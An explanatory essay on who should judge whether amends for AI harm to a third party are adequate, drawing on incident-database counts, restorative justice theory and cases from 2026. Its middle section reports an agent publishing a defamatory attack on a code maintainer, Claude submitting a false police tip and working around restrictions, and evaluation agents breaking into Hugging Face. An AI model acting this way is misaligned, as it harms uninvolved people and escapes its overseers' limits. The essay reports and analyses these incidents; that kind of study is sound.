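# Who should decide whether an AI system has made amends to a harmed third party

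## What it means to make amends, and who decides today

Making amends means repairing a wrong done to someone else. An AI system can harm people who had nothing to do with it, and someone then has to judge whether the repair is good enough. There is no settled rule about who that should be. In practice, the company responsible usually decides, often because no one else acts.

In a hypothetical case, a property company sets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to research local tradespeople and publish short profiles of them. The agent confuses two people with the same name and publishes a profile falsely stating that an electrician, who has never heard of the agent, has a conviction for fraud. Two of her clients cancel. When she complains, the company deletes the profile, posts a two-sentence statement of regret and offers her $500. The company considers the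 matter closed, but she doesn't, because copies of the profile still turn up in searches and nobody has told her former clients that it was false. Who is entitled to decide whether the company has made amends?

Real cases come close to this one. In one, ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that OpenAI's system later began to search current news articles for information, and that the digital rights group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority. They found no report of a decision or a fine.

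### The terms

The electrician is a harmed third party, a person or group harmed by an AI system they did not build, deploy or choose to use. People in roughly her position appear often in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted 962 of its entries by who suffered the harm. The largest group, present in 39% of incidents, was "the public", meaning people harmed during ordinary civic activities that they could not opt out of, such as walking down the street. That category overlaps with harmed third parties but does not match them exactly, and the database is not a representative sample.

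The developer is the organisation that built the AI system, here the firm whose model drives the agent. The deployer is the organisation or person that put the system to use, here the property company. Richards and colleagues found that one organisation held both roles in almost 45% of incidents. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer more narrowly, excluding anyone who uses a system privately. If a neighbour had run the agent as a hobby, he would not be a deployer under the Act, although the harm to the electrician would be the same.

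Making amends means repairing a wrong for the person harmed by acknowledging it, apologizing, correcting it, compensating them, and taking steps to keep it from happening again. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides responses to AI harm into the four kinds in its title. Recourse halts the harm, in this case by deleting the profile. Repair corrects it, which would mean writing to the lost clients. Reparation compensates for it, in this case with the $500. Prevention stops harm before it occurs, and making the agent check identities before it publishes would do that for the next electrician.

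An apology fits none of the four, and neither does a plain admission of fault. Both are central to restorative justice, in which those who caused a harm and those who suffered it work out together how to repair it. A United Nations handbook, as summarized by the US Office of Justice Programs, defines a restorative process as one in which victim and offender "participate together actively in the resolution of matters arising from the crime", usually with a facilitator's help. The outcome is an agreement. The European Forum for Restorative Justice (2020), describing the handbook's second edition, adds that taking part is voluntary and that the process focuses more on the harm to the victim than on the broken law. These definitions assume a crime and an offender who can attend in person. A false profile may not be a crime, and it comes from one or two companies and a piece of software. The idea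 that the harmed person helps to settle the repair still applies, since an agreement needs her consent.

### Four decisions in one

"Has the company made amends?" looks like a single question. It contains four, and much confusion comes from running them together.

*What happened, and who answers for it?* The agent may have merged two people's records, or the developer's model may have invented the conviction. The answer affects whether the deployer, the developer or both should respond, but it is in logs that the electrician cannot see. Air Canada disputed its responsibility after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument.

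Agreement on the facts does not settle what is owed. An Air Canada representative admitted that the airline's chatbot had misled a passenger, and the airline promised to update it but refused him a refund. A tribunal then ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. He was a customer using the chatbot, so the case did not involve a harmed third party.

*Has the responsible party delivered it?* It is easier to report a promise than to check whether it was kept. Popchanovska and colleagues describe how the technology site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors, then told its staff in January that it would stop generating articles with AI. In February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. For the electrician, delivery would mean that the copies are gone from search results and the agent no longer confuses people who share a name.

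Only the harmed person can accept amends as enough. A court may close the case without her acceptance, and she may still feel wronged after receiving full payment. She may also be content with a frank apology that has no legal value. A signed settlement is some evidence that she accepts the amends, but it is weak evidence if she needed the money.

A different person or body could make each of these decisions. A regulator with the power to demand logs could establish what happened. The electrician and the property company could negotiate what is owed, with a tribunal stepping in if they fail to agree. A technical auditor could look for surviving copies and test the agent on other people with common names, which the electrician could hardly do herself. She would still decide whether to accept the amends. In the story, the property company made the first three decisions alone and took her acceptance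 for granted. An argument that harmed people should decide can therefore be strong for one decision and weak for another. Being wronged gives the electrician authority over whether she is satisfied, but it doesn't give her special knowledge of the agent's logs.

### Who decides now

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count of what follows AI harm. It starts from all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. Three researchers reviewed the incidents by hand and identified 671 in which something tangible had followed, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. They used a random sample of 200 of these to build a taxonomy of ten actions, grouped under four goals: acknowledgment, attribution, remedy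 and reform. They found no new kind of action in twenty further incidents. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then labeled the remaining incidents by which actions occurred and who initiated them. In a check on 200 cases, the model matched human labels 87% of the time for the action and 79% of the time for the actor.

The counts below come from Xiao and colleagues. "AI companies" includes both developers and deployers, and the last column shows how often harmed people who had not used the system initiated the action.

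| Action | Incidents | Most frequent actor | Harmed non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | 541 (51%) | AI companies (489) | 0 |
| Investigation | 357 (34%) | Regulators and government (220) | 0 |
| Lawsuit | 176 (17%) | Harmed users (84) | 27 |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 (11%) | AI companies (97) | 0 |
| Fines, charges, dismissals | 114 (11%) | Regulators and government (101) | 0 |
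| Design change | 112 (11%) | AI companies (109) | 0 |
| Public outcry | 95 (9%) | General public (70) | about 6 |
| Change of law or policy | 79 (7%) | Regulators and government (54) | 0 |
| Compensation | 65 (6%) | AI companies (53) | 0 |
| Discontinued product or feature | 47 (4%) | AI companies (39) | 0 |

The most common response by far is a statement, which can be a denial or justification as well as an apology. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

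Some form of remedy appears in 15% of incidents, but this figure is a poor guide to what harmed people received. It combines compensation with criminal charges, dismissals and fines, which normally go to the state. It also excludes content removal, which the electrician wanted first. Xiao and colleagues discuss content removal alongside remedy, but their summary table lists it under reform, and their total for reform (28% of incidents) cannot be reached without it.

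The counts show that companies do not control all four decisions. Regulators and government bodies investigated what happened in 220 incidents, and AI companies did so in only 72. But about two thirds of the incidents have no recorded investigation, so the company's own statement, if there is one, is the main account.

Companies have far more influence over what is owed. AI companies provided the compensation in 53 of the 65 cases, sometimes under a court order. In the case most like the electrician's, a Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 after its autocomplete suggestions damaged an entrepreneur's reputation. In another, a background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate checks without a court ruling. Xiao and colleagues conclude that corporate discretion or legal negotiation typically determines who gets compensation and in what form, with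 little involvement from the people harmed.

None of the ten actions covers delivery or acceptance. The taxonomy is based on incident reports, so the gap suggests that reporters seldom return to ask whether a company kept its promise or whether the harmed person was satisfied. Figma's chief executive launched an internal review of an AI feature suspected of copying designs, but the company never fully disclosed the findings.

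The row of zeros for harmed non-users means that none were coded as initiating compensation, a design change or a new policy. They may still have received compensation, and their lawsuits may have had an effect, because the row records only who initiated an action. When a harmed person sues and wins, the suit appears under lawsuits and the resulting payment appears under the company. Private bargaining would not appear at all.

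### How far to trust the numbers

Private settlements are the most serious gap in the data. The repository draws on news articles and other public sources, so it misses any payment that both sides kept quiet, and confidentiality may well be most common where companies pay most readily. The true rate of compensation could be much higher than 6%. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AIAAIC's definition of an incident includes events that only potentially cause harm. Some entries may have nobody to compensate, which would also make the 6% figure too low.

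Coding errors could also make the 6% figure too high or too low. Xiao and colleagues checked the model's coding of compensation on 20 cases and found 16 correct. They do not say how many of the four errors were false positives, and because compensation is so rare, even a modest number of false positives would distort the total. It is therefore safer to say "a small minority" than "6%".

Company disclosures cannot fill the gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. This is a narrow test, because those filings are meant to inform investors. But the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to go only to authorities, not to the public. Voluntary accounts are also scarce. The AI Incident Database began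 tagging responses in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 tagged reports were official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer. Those five expressed an intention to learn but did not include what the company had learned.

The newer and larger count by Popchanovska and colleagues covers 9,705 entries from three databases, including AIAAIC. A language model found a reported response in about seven out of ten entries and sorted those responses into categories. Financial and market responses appeared in 12.6% to 15.8% of the classified records, depending on the database, or roughly 9% to 11% of all entries. This is higher than the 6% reported by Xiao and colleagues, but the figures are not directly comparable because the category includes app store removals and sales moratoria as well as compensation, and an incident listed in two databases can count twice.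 Explicit denial appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4% of classified records, which Popchanovska and colleagues consider too low because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. Neither count suggests that paying harmed people is a usual response to AI harm, and neither can show how often the people paid thought the sum was fair.

### Three positions

The dispute is over who should have the final say. One position gives it to the harmed person, because she bears the loss and knows best whether it has been made good. Another leaves it with the developer or deployer, which holds the logs and the money and can change the system. The third gives it to a court, regulator, ombudsman or panel that is independent of both sides.

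## Whether an AI system can make amends itself: three incidents of 2026

All three positions give the final say to people or the institutions they run. But the agent that published the false profile of the electrician could also delete it, write to her former clients and apologize to her, perhaps before anyone at the property company noticed the mistake. If that counted as making amends, the company would have little left to answer for. Three incidents from 2026 help test the idea. In one, an AI agent apologized to the man it had attacked, and he wrote about the case in detail.

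### The agent that apologized

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent to work by itself for days. Shambaugh closed the request because the matplotlib team wants every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code, and because it had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the case, that the agent also presented invented details as fact.

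It is hard to say how much harm this did. Weiss (2026) interviewed Shambaugh about a month later for an actuaries' magazine, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Shambaugh didn't consider the post libelous and said it hadn't bothered him personally, but it bothered him that other people might read it and believe it, and some did. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked straight to the agent's post and readers had not seen his account or the original discussion.

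He replied to the attack in the discussion under the code request. He offered the agent "grace", refrained from the ban such an attack would normally bring, and wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct.

The agent's apology has the same date as the attack, February 11. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves a copy. In it the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It conceded that maintainers have good reasons for the limits they set, and that it should have asked for clarification. It promised to read a project's policies before contributing and to limit its replies to the work. But the agent didn't identify a single false claim in the attack, and it left the attack online. It also kept submitting code elsewhere, and the blogger Willison (2026) described it as "still running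 riot" across open-source projects after the apology. A press report in the AI Incident Database called it unclear whether the bot or its human creator had written the apology.

Shambaugh neither accepted nor rejected this apology in his posts, and he didn't write about it as something that called for forgiveness. He gave it one sentence in the first post, and in the next sentence he pointed out that the agent was still proposing code changes. He returned to the apology in the fourth post while trying to work out whether a human had directed the attack. He counted it as evidence against that, since somebody using the agent to troll him would hardly have had it apologize.

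The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment", and claimed to have sent it only very short messages and to have neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." By then Shambaugh had published three posts explaining the harm, so the "if" is hard to excuse. The operator's parting words to the agent, "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out", were about as close as anyone came to declaring the matter closed.

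Shambaugh mostly believed the operator's story. He put the chance that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human had posed as an agent at 5%. He was less impressed by the apology, which he called "half-hearted" and listed as evidence that the operator had directed or approved the attack, along with the operator's anonymity and the six-day wait. He also noted that the operator had never explained why the agent kept running during those six days. He asked the operator to shut it down, and asked GitHub, where the agent had been submitting code, to preserve the account as a public record. The agent did stop posting on GitHub. Shambaugh mentioned no offer of compensation in his posts and didn't ask for any.

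A second AI error in the same affair offers a comparison. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and printed quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. After he pointed this out, the site retracted the article and admitted what had happened. The reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh described this as an example of trust and reputation working as they should, and contrasted it with an agent that was "untraceable, unaccountable". He wasn't fully satisfied with Ars Technica either, but he knew whom to ask for more. He asked the site to restore the original text and state the specific reason for the retraction, because readers might otherwise conclude that the underlying story was false.

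### Two companies that spoke for their models

The false tip in Philadelphia did far less visible damage. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on the police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders listed there. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably did little harm to the investigation.

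CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives October 7 as the date on which Anthropic notified the police, which was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes their reaction in its title. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reason for taking the matter seriously: "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

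On October 9, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

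"Minimal" may well be accurate, if it refers to the tip's effect on the murder investigation. But the police were complaining that a company's software had interfered with their work and that they were the last to hear of it. A company that measures only the effect on the investigation will tend to think it owes very little. The police also spoke on behalf of the families, but a family might feel more strongly about a false lead than the police do, or might prefer never to have heard of it.

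In the third and largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, which called the break-in a "warning shot", disclosed it the same month. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, found in a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs. In August the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which gave the public a source of facts besides OpenAI.

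It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI offered Hugging Face, or whether Hugging Face accepted. A private settlement would not appear in the public record of this case, just as it would not appear in the incident databases. California did not regard the matter as closed. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state sued on November 16. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

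That lawsuit makes it harder to say when a case is closed, because the state is suing over a danger to the public, while Hugging Face suffered the break-in. OpenAI could satisfy Hugging Face completely and still face the state in court, or lose to the state without repairing anything for Hugging Face.

### What an AI system can put into an apology

Most of what researchers know about apologies from AI systems concerns apologies to users, not to third parties such as Shambaugh. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2023 and described apologies by five elements: the outcome, the interaction, the offence, the recipient and the offender. It examines how an apology can help people and AI systems recover when an interaction goes wrong. This makes sense for a user who has caught a chatbot in an error and may want to continue the conversation,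 but Shambaugh had no working relationship with MJ Rathbun to restore.

In a more recent experiment, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 online participants pairs of chatbot apologies for a biased answer, a fabrication and a factual error. The apologies were rote, explained the mistake or expressed empathy. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favored empathy for the biased answer and had no clear preference for the fabrication. The results suggest that the wording of an AI apology matters to people and that stock phrases do poorly. But this experiment has the same limitation, because participants were choosing between apologies in a scenario and had lost no clients and had no reputation at stake. Their preference for one apology over another also doesn't mean that either would be enough.

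People usually expect an apology to include an admission of what happened, acceptance of responsibility, regret, some repair and a promise to do better. An AI system is much better able to provide some of these than others.

An AI system can admit fault. MJ Rathbun did so on the day of the attack, while the police in Philadelphia waited until October for an admission. An agent that reported its unauthorized actions as soon as it took them would help harmed people, because companies otherwise have to search their records for such actions, as Anthropic did with its 141,000 runs. But an agent's description of its own conduct can be wrong. In a later comment that Shambaugh reproduces, MJ Rathbun discussed guidance from its operator and also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it much. The personality file that the agent published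 was better evidence, since most of it matched the version the operator released. An agent's admission is a good reason to check the logs, which are more reliable evidence of what it did.

The difficulty is deciding who was responsible. In the same comment, the agent objected to the argument that its operator was responsible. It wrote that a human subordinate can learn from a reprimand or lose the job, whereas "I can only operate within the parameters I was given." It added that a boss who gives a warning only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, because the operator's fault would be failing to give the warning in time. If one accepts the whole comment, the operator is mostly excused, the agent couldn't have done otherwise, and Shambaugh has nobody left to blame. Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot would have had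 the same effect, but a passenger could at least name the airline in a claim.

An agent that accepts responsibility too readily creates a similar problem. Suppose the property company's agent writes to the electrician that the mistake was entirely the agent's own. She gets an apology, but the company can use the same message to deflect blame from itself, and a more gracious message serves that purpose better.

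A written expression of regret counts for little here, whether or not AI systems have feelings. People value an apology partly because they believe it is sincere, and one way to show sincerity is to do something difficult or embarrassing. MJ Rathbun could produce a regretful post as easily as an indignant one, and it produced both on the same day. Shambaugh wrote that the agent had no "inner voice telling it right from wrong". Some of his readers disagreed and took the apology as a sign of real remorse, but even if they were right, he could not have known that from the text.

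An AI system could contribute substantially to repair. MJ Rathbun ran its own website, so it could have replaced the attack with a correction at the same address. Everyone who followed a direct link would then have seen the correction, and these were the readers most inclined to take MJ Rathbun's side. No human could have reached them as efficiently. In the electrician's case, an agent could look for surviving copies of the false profile every day for a year, ask each site to remove them, and draft letters to her former clients. Most companies would not pay an employee to do that much for her.

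The incidents also show limits to what an agent should repair itself. Deleting a post removes evidence, and Shambaugh wanted the agent's account preserved, so a visible correction would have suited him better than deletion. Repair can also repeat the original wrong. Claude could in principle have sent the Philadelphia police a second form withdrawing the first, but that would have been another unrequested submission to a murder investigation, and the police would have had no more reason to trust it. Nobody at Hugging Face would have wanted the same agents back inside its systems to clean up. An agent can safely fix what it controls, but when a repair involves other people's property, it should report what it did and wait for permission.

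In *Revenge of the A.I. Bot* (2026), a podcast episode with Shambaugh as guest, the hosts observe that people already give agents their credit cards and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent with such access could compensate someone within minutes, but the money would come from the account's owner. If the property company let its agent pay the electrician $500, the company would have decided on the amount and would be the one paying her, just as a shop pays when it lets a cashier issue refunds.

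MJ Rathbun also promised to do better, and Shambaugh recorded no further attacks, although the agent didn't stay active for long. An OpenClaw agent carries no memory from one session to the next except what is in its files, and both the agent and the operator can change those files. A promise on a blog won't affect the agent's later sessions unless someone writes it into the files and keeps it there. MJ Rathbun's personality file included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. When Weiss asked whether the operator could have corrected the agent instead of shutting it down, Shambaugh replied that an agent with a different core personality would be a different entity. If he is right, changing the personality enough to make the promise believable would also replace the agent that made it. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access is a stronger safeguard because it works whether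 or not Claude has learned anything, and only Anthropic could impose it.

### Whether somebody answerable has to stand behind it

One view is that only an answerable person or company can make amends, because apologizing partly means staying available to the person harmed. She can come back with questions, complain if the promised correction never appears, and sue or damage the wrongdoer's reputation if the complaint fails. She can't do any of this to an AI agent, and shutting the agent down has little effect on the operator, who can start another one that afternoon.

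Shambaugh's reactions fit this view fairly well. He disliked the apology from the operator, who was presumably human, but approved of the one from Ars Technica, an organization whose AI tool had also published falsehoods about him. Being human evidently didn't make the difference, but the operator was anonymous, unlike Ars Technica. However, this is one man's response to a few apologies, which differed in other ways too. Ars Technica admitted its error plainly and withdrew the article, while the operator hedged. Shambaugh might have disliked the same grudging "if" just as much from a named operator.

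The opposing view focuses on what harmed people need. If the electrician wants the false profile gone and her clients informed, it makes no difference to her business whether a person or a program does it. This argument is persuasive about correction, especially when nobody answerable can be found. Weiss reports Shambaugh's explanation that identifying the operator against their will would have taken a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google, and perhaps more. Few people would pursue this over a blog post. For someone in that position, an agent that corrects its own falsehoods may provide the only repair available, and it would be perverse to refuse it because the agent can't be sued.

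The two views conflict less than they seem to. An agent can do much of the work of making amends, and the harmed person may rightly value that work. But the agent can't owe the amends, because it has nothing of its own to lose and may not exist next month when another copy of the profile turns up and someone has to deal with it. An agent's apology therefore shouldn't reduce what its deployer or developer owes, though any repairs it has completed should. If the property company's agent deletes the profile and writes a moving letter, the company can take credit for the deletion but still has to apologize itself.

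The practical obstacle is finding out who is responsible for the agent. In *Revenge of the A.I. Bot*, Shambaugh said that responsibility ultimately has to lie with the person who releases an agent. He suggested something like license plates so that others could trace agents to their owners, though he admitted that he didn't have the full answer. Philadelphia's police and Hugging Face had a company to deal with. Shambaugh had only an anonymous post, and any right he might have had to judge the amends would have been of little use without somebody to demand them from.

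## The case for letting the harmed person decide

Unlike Shambaugh, the electrician knows whom to ask for amends. She could fairly complain that the dispute was hers and that the property company closed it without asking her. That complaint is the first argument for giving her the final say.

### Whose dispute it is

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie made much the same complaint about criminal courts in *Conflicts as Property* (1977). He argued that a conflict belongs to the people involved in it, and that lawyers and other professionals steal it from them. In *Participatory justice*, a chapter of his later book *Limits to Pain*, he wrote that the victim of a crime loses twice, first to the offender and then to the state, which takes over the case and leaves the victim out.

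Christie thought the worst loss was the chance for the two sides to argue with each other. Lawyers learn which facts are relevant, and this training makes them unable to let the parties decide that for themselves. A thief and a householder might want to talk about which of them is richer, or whether the thief was drunk. The electrician might want to ask why the company was publishing profiles of people without their asking, though the answer hardly matters to a claim for lost income. Christie even suggested that taking part may be more important than reaching a solution.

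His complaint has to be adapted for AI harm because he was writing about the state, and the counts by Xiao and colleagues suggest that the state often plays no part after an AI system harms someone. The electrician has lost control of her dispute to the other party, which is worse than losing control of it to a judge.

Still, the comparison with property supports less than it seems to, because a conflict has at least two owners. If this one belongs to the electrician and the company together, neither may settle it alone. In practice, calling a process restorative also doesn't return the dispute to the people involved. Wood and Suzuki (2020), in *Are conflicts property?*, suggest that restorative conferences for criminal cases in most English-speaking countries now raise many of the concerns that Christie had about courts.

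### Needs and obligations

Howard Zehr directed the first victim-offender conferencing program in the United States, and his argument starts from what the harmed person needs. Zehr (2009) argues in *Restorative justice in threes* that harm creates needs, needs create obligations, and the obligation is to put the harm right. Where a criminal court asks which rule someone broke and what the offender deserves, Zehr would ask who has been hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it.

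*Principles of Restorative Justice* (Zehr and Mika, 1998) lists the needs that justice should start from, including information, vindication, restitution and the chance to testify. For the electrician, information would mean learning how the agent confused her with someone else and who saw the profile. Vindication would mean the company telling her former clients that she has no conviction. The company's $500 partly meets the need for restitution but none of the others. The company might have done better by asking her, since she knows which clients canceled and what they believed.

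This is an argument from knowledge, so it doesn't extend to technical questions about the agent, which she can't answer.

In Zehr's 2002 definition, reproduced in NACRJ's *Overview of Restorative Justice*, the people with a stake in an offense "collectively identify" the harms, needs and obligations, and he doesn't conclude that victims should decide alone. Zehr and Mika want victims to help define what the offender owes, and they prefer mutual agreement to an imposed outcome. They also accept that offenders who won't take on their obligations voluntarily may have to be made to, presumably by someone other than the victim.

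### Repair as a moral task

The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) is about what people should do after someone has done wrong. Walker describes moral repair as the move from loss and damage back to some stability in moral relations, which depend on trust and on the hope that others will keep to shared standards. She focuses on the victim because repair means setting things right for the victim before anyone else. She also thinks repair is too important to leave entirely to wrongdoers, who tend to play down their responsibility, often most in the gravest cases.

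Walker opens with Ariel Dorfman's play *Death and the Maiden*. Paulina, who survived torture under a military government, captures a doctor she believes was her torturer. A new truth commission will investigate only cases that ended in death, so no one will hear hers. She imagines doing to him everything he did to her, then decides she really wants a full confession in his own handwriting, which no sum of money could replace.

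Walker (2006) makes this a condition in the book's last chapter, *Making Amends*. Compensation counts as amends only if it comes from an acceptance of responsibility for the wrong. Otherwise it may be generous, or even dutiful, but it isn't amends. If the property company expresses regret for the situation in its two-sentence statement but admits nothing, then by this standard the $500 isn't amends, even if the electrician is delighted with it. So Walker's account protects the harmed person partly by setting a minimum that her own satisfaction can't replace.

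A company might answer that it did no wrong, because nobody there could have predicted what the agent would write. In *Reparative Justice*, the philosopher Erin Kelly argues that a duty to repair requires less fault than blame or punishment does. Someone has that duty if they acted badly enough that it is fairer for them to bear the burden than for the injured person or uninvolved people to bear it. A company that published profiles without checking them would probably meet that test, even if no employee deserved blame for the invented conviction. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that contributed to the error unintentionally. Kelly's argument establishes who owes repair, but not who should decide how much they owe.

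### What only she can release

Another argument, which doesn't depend on what the electrician knows or needs, is that only she has the authority to forgive the company. Philosophers call this authority standing. If a woman lends money to a friend, her neighbor can't cancel the debt, however sensible that would be. Wrongs seem to work the same way. The company owes the electrician something, so only she can release it from that debt. A judge can close the case, and strangers online can decide that the company has suffered enough, but neither can forgive on her behalf.

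Forgiving and releasing are different acts. She might forgive the company and still expect to be paid, or drop her claim because she is tired of it and stay angry for years. According to Wilburn's (2007) review of *Moral Repair*, Walker treats forgiveness as a variable human practice, in which someone can forgive while some bad feeling remains, or without wanting anything more to do with the wrongdoer. Zehr and Gohar (2003), in *The Little Book of Restorative Justice*, insist that nobody should press a victim to forgive. Ali Gohar, who adapted the book for readers in Pakistan and Afghanistan, adds that in communal settings elders often help to bring forgiveness about, and that governments usually respect what the victim and the community decide. This gives more people a say than the argument from standing allows, although the victim is still one of them.

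The harmed person's standing has limits. The lender can cancel the loan, but she can't decide that her friend owes twice as much, or turn down full repayment and go on calling him a defaulter. Suppose fair amends for the electrician are $4,000 and a letter to each client. The company needs her consent to give any less. Once it has delivered all of it, the company has given her what it owed whether or not she agrees, though she may still refuse to forgive.

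The comparison with a loan is incomplete, because a loan is for a stated amount and a wrong isn't. What would repair this wrong depends partly on her. She might prefer a visible correction to a deletion, or not want the company to contact her clients, and it would be odd for anyone to overrule her on that. Her accounts, however, would show anyone how much income she lost. Her standing therefore gives her nearly complete authority over whether to accept amends and a good deal over their form, but not much over the amount.

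### The Ofqual grades in Bangladesh

*After Harm* (Wong and Rieder, 2025) applies Walker's account to algorithms. Its main case concerns students in Bangladesh who were taking British school qualifications in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped exams and an algorithm adjusted their grades. The algorithm, known by the name of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, was a statistical formula far simpler than a current AI system, but the students and their teachers had neither built nor chosen it.

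After protests, the British exam boards withdrew the adjusted grades worldwide. This formally corrected the error, but a case study by Ehsan and colleagues, which Wong and Rieder rely on, found that students still had a "bitter aftertaste" after their grades went up. Many students later apologized to their teachers, who had taken the blame, but the teachers still resented the exam boards for using them as "human shields". Ehsan and colleagues call such lasting effects an algorithmic imprint.

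Wong and Rieder conclude that switching a system off, reversing its decisions and paying compensation can still leave moral damage. They want those responsible, including whoever authorized the system's use, to admit the wrong, apologize and assure people it won't happen again. They also want a public reaffirmation of the standards the system broke. In the Ofqual case, this would include an apology to the teachers as well as the students.

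The teachers are the best evidence here for asking harmed people what they need. They had no grades of their own to correct, so a body that looked only at grades would have concluded that they needed no repair. But Wong and Rieder ask for victims to have a voice and recognition, not the final say. The requirements they set out are mostly tasks for wrongdoers and the wider community. A study of how people felt after the reversal can't settle whether a share in choosing the remedy would have removed the lingering bad feelings.

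### A restorative conference, step by step

The restorative conference turns these ideas into a procedure. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that researchers have tested most carefully.

Before a conference, a trained facilitator, usually a police officer, speaks separately to the offender and the victim, explains what a conference is, and asks each whether they would agree to one. If both do, the facilitator picks a time that suits the victim. Everyone sits in a circle in a private room, perhaps in a school or a police station, and the meeting can last from one hour to three or more. The participants include family, friends and others whom the crime affected, and the facilitator introduces each person by their emotional connection to it.

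The offender speaks first and describes what he did. The victim and the others then describe the harm. Once they have finished, the facilitator asks how the offender might repair it. Anyone, including the offender, may make suggestions, and the group usually reaches a consensus. During a refreshment break, the facilitator writes up the agreement and the offender signs it. The facilitator then files it with a court, a police unit or some other body that can press the offender to keep to it.

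The order matters because, if the property company had followed it, someone from the company would have had to explain the false profile to the electrician and hear about the canceled jobs before anyone mentioned $500. Filing the agreement would also have helped get the company's promises kept, because another body would have known what they were.

A victim can decline to meet for a conference or, if she takes part, withhold her agreement from the plan. She also helps write the plan, though the offender has to agree to it too. This gives her far more say than the electrician had. In trials, victims have generally been more satisfied after a conference than after ordinary processing.

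Some of this would change if the offender were a company. Strang and colleagues excluded trials on drunk driving and on shoplifting from businesses because the offenders in those cases never faced a person whose suffering they had caused. They suspect that conferences work partly because the offender meets that person. In a conference about AI harm, the person who suffered would be present, but the company's representative might be a lawyer who had only just learned of the agent. The two sides would still exchange information and write a plan, but the meeting might lose its emotional force.

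The company would also control whether a conference took place. Johnstone (2017), in *Restorative Justice for Victims*, points out that nearly all schemes require the offender to admit involvement, so a victim's access depends on the offender's decision. Johnstone also finds two reasons for inviting victims, which can conflict. One is to help the victim heal, and the other is to make the offender see what he did and change. If a company learned a great deal from listening to the electrician, but her clients still thought she was a fraud, the conference would have served the company when it should have served her.

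### Sole verdict, veto or joint decision

"The harmed person should decide" can mean at least three things. Under a sole verdict, the electrician names the amends and the company has to provide them. If she has a veto, the company or someone else proposes amends, and the matter stays open until she accepts a proposal. In a joint decision, she and the company draw up a plan together, and neither can impose one alone.

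If she alone decided, she could demand $50,000. If she had only a veto, she could turn down the $500 and wait for a better offer. If the decision were joint, she might say that she cares less about the money than about her clients, and ask for the letters.

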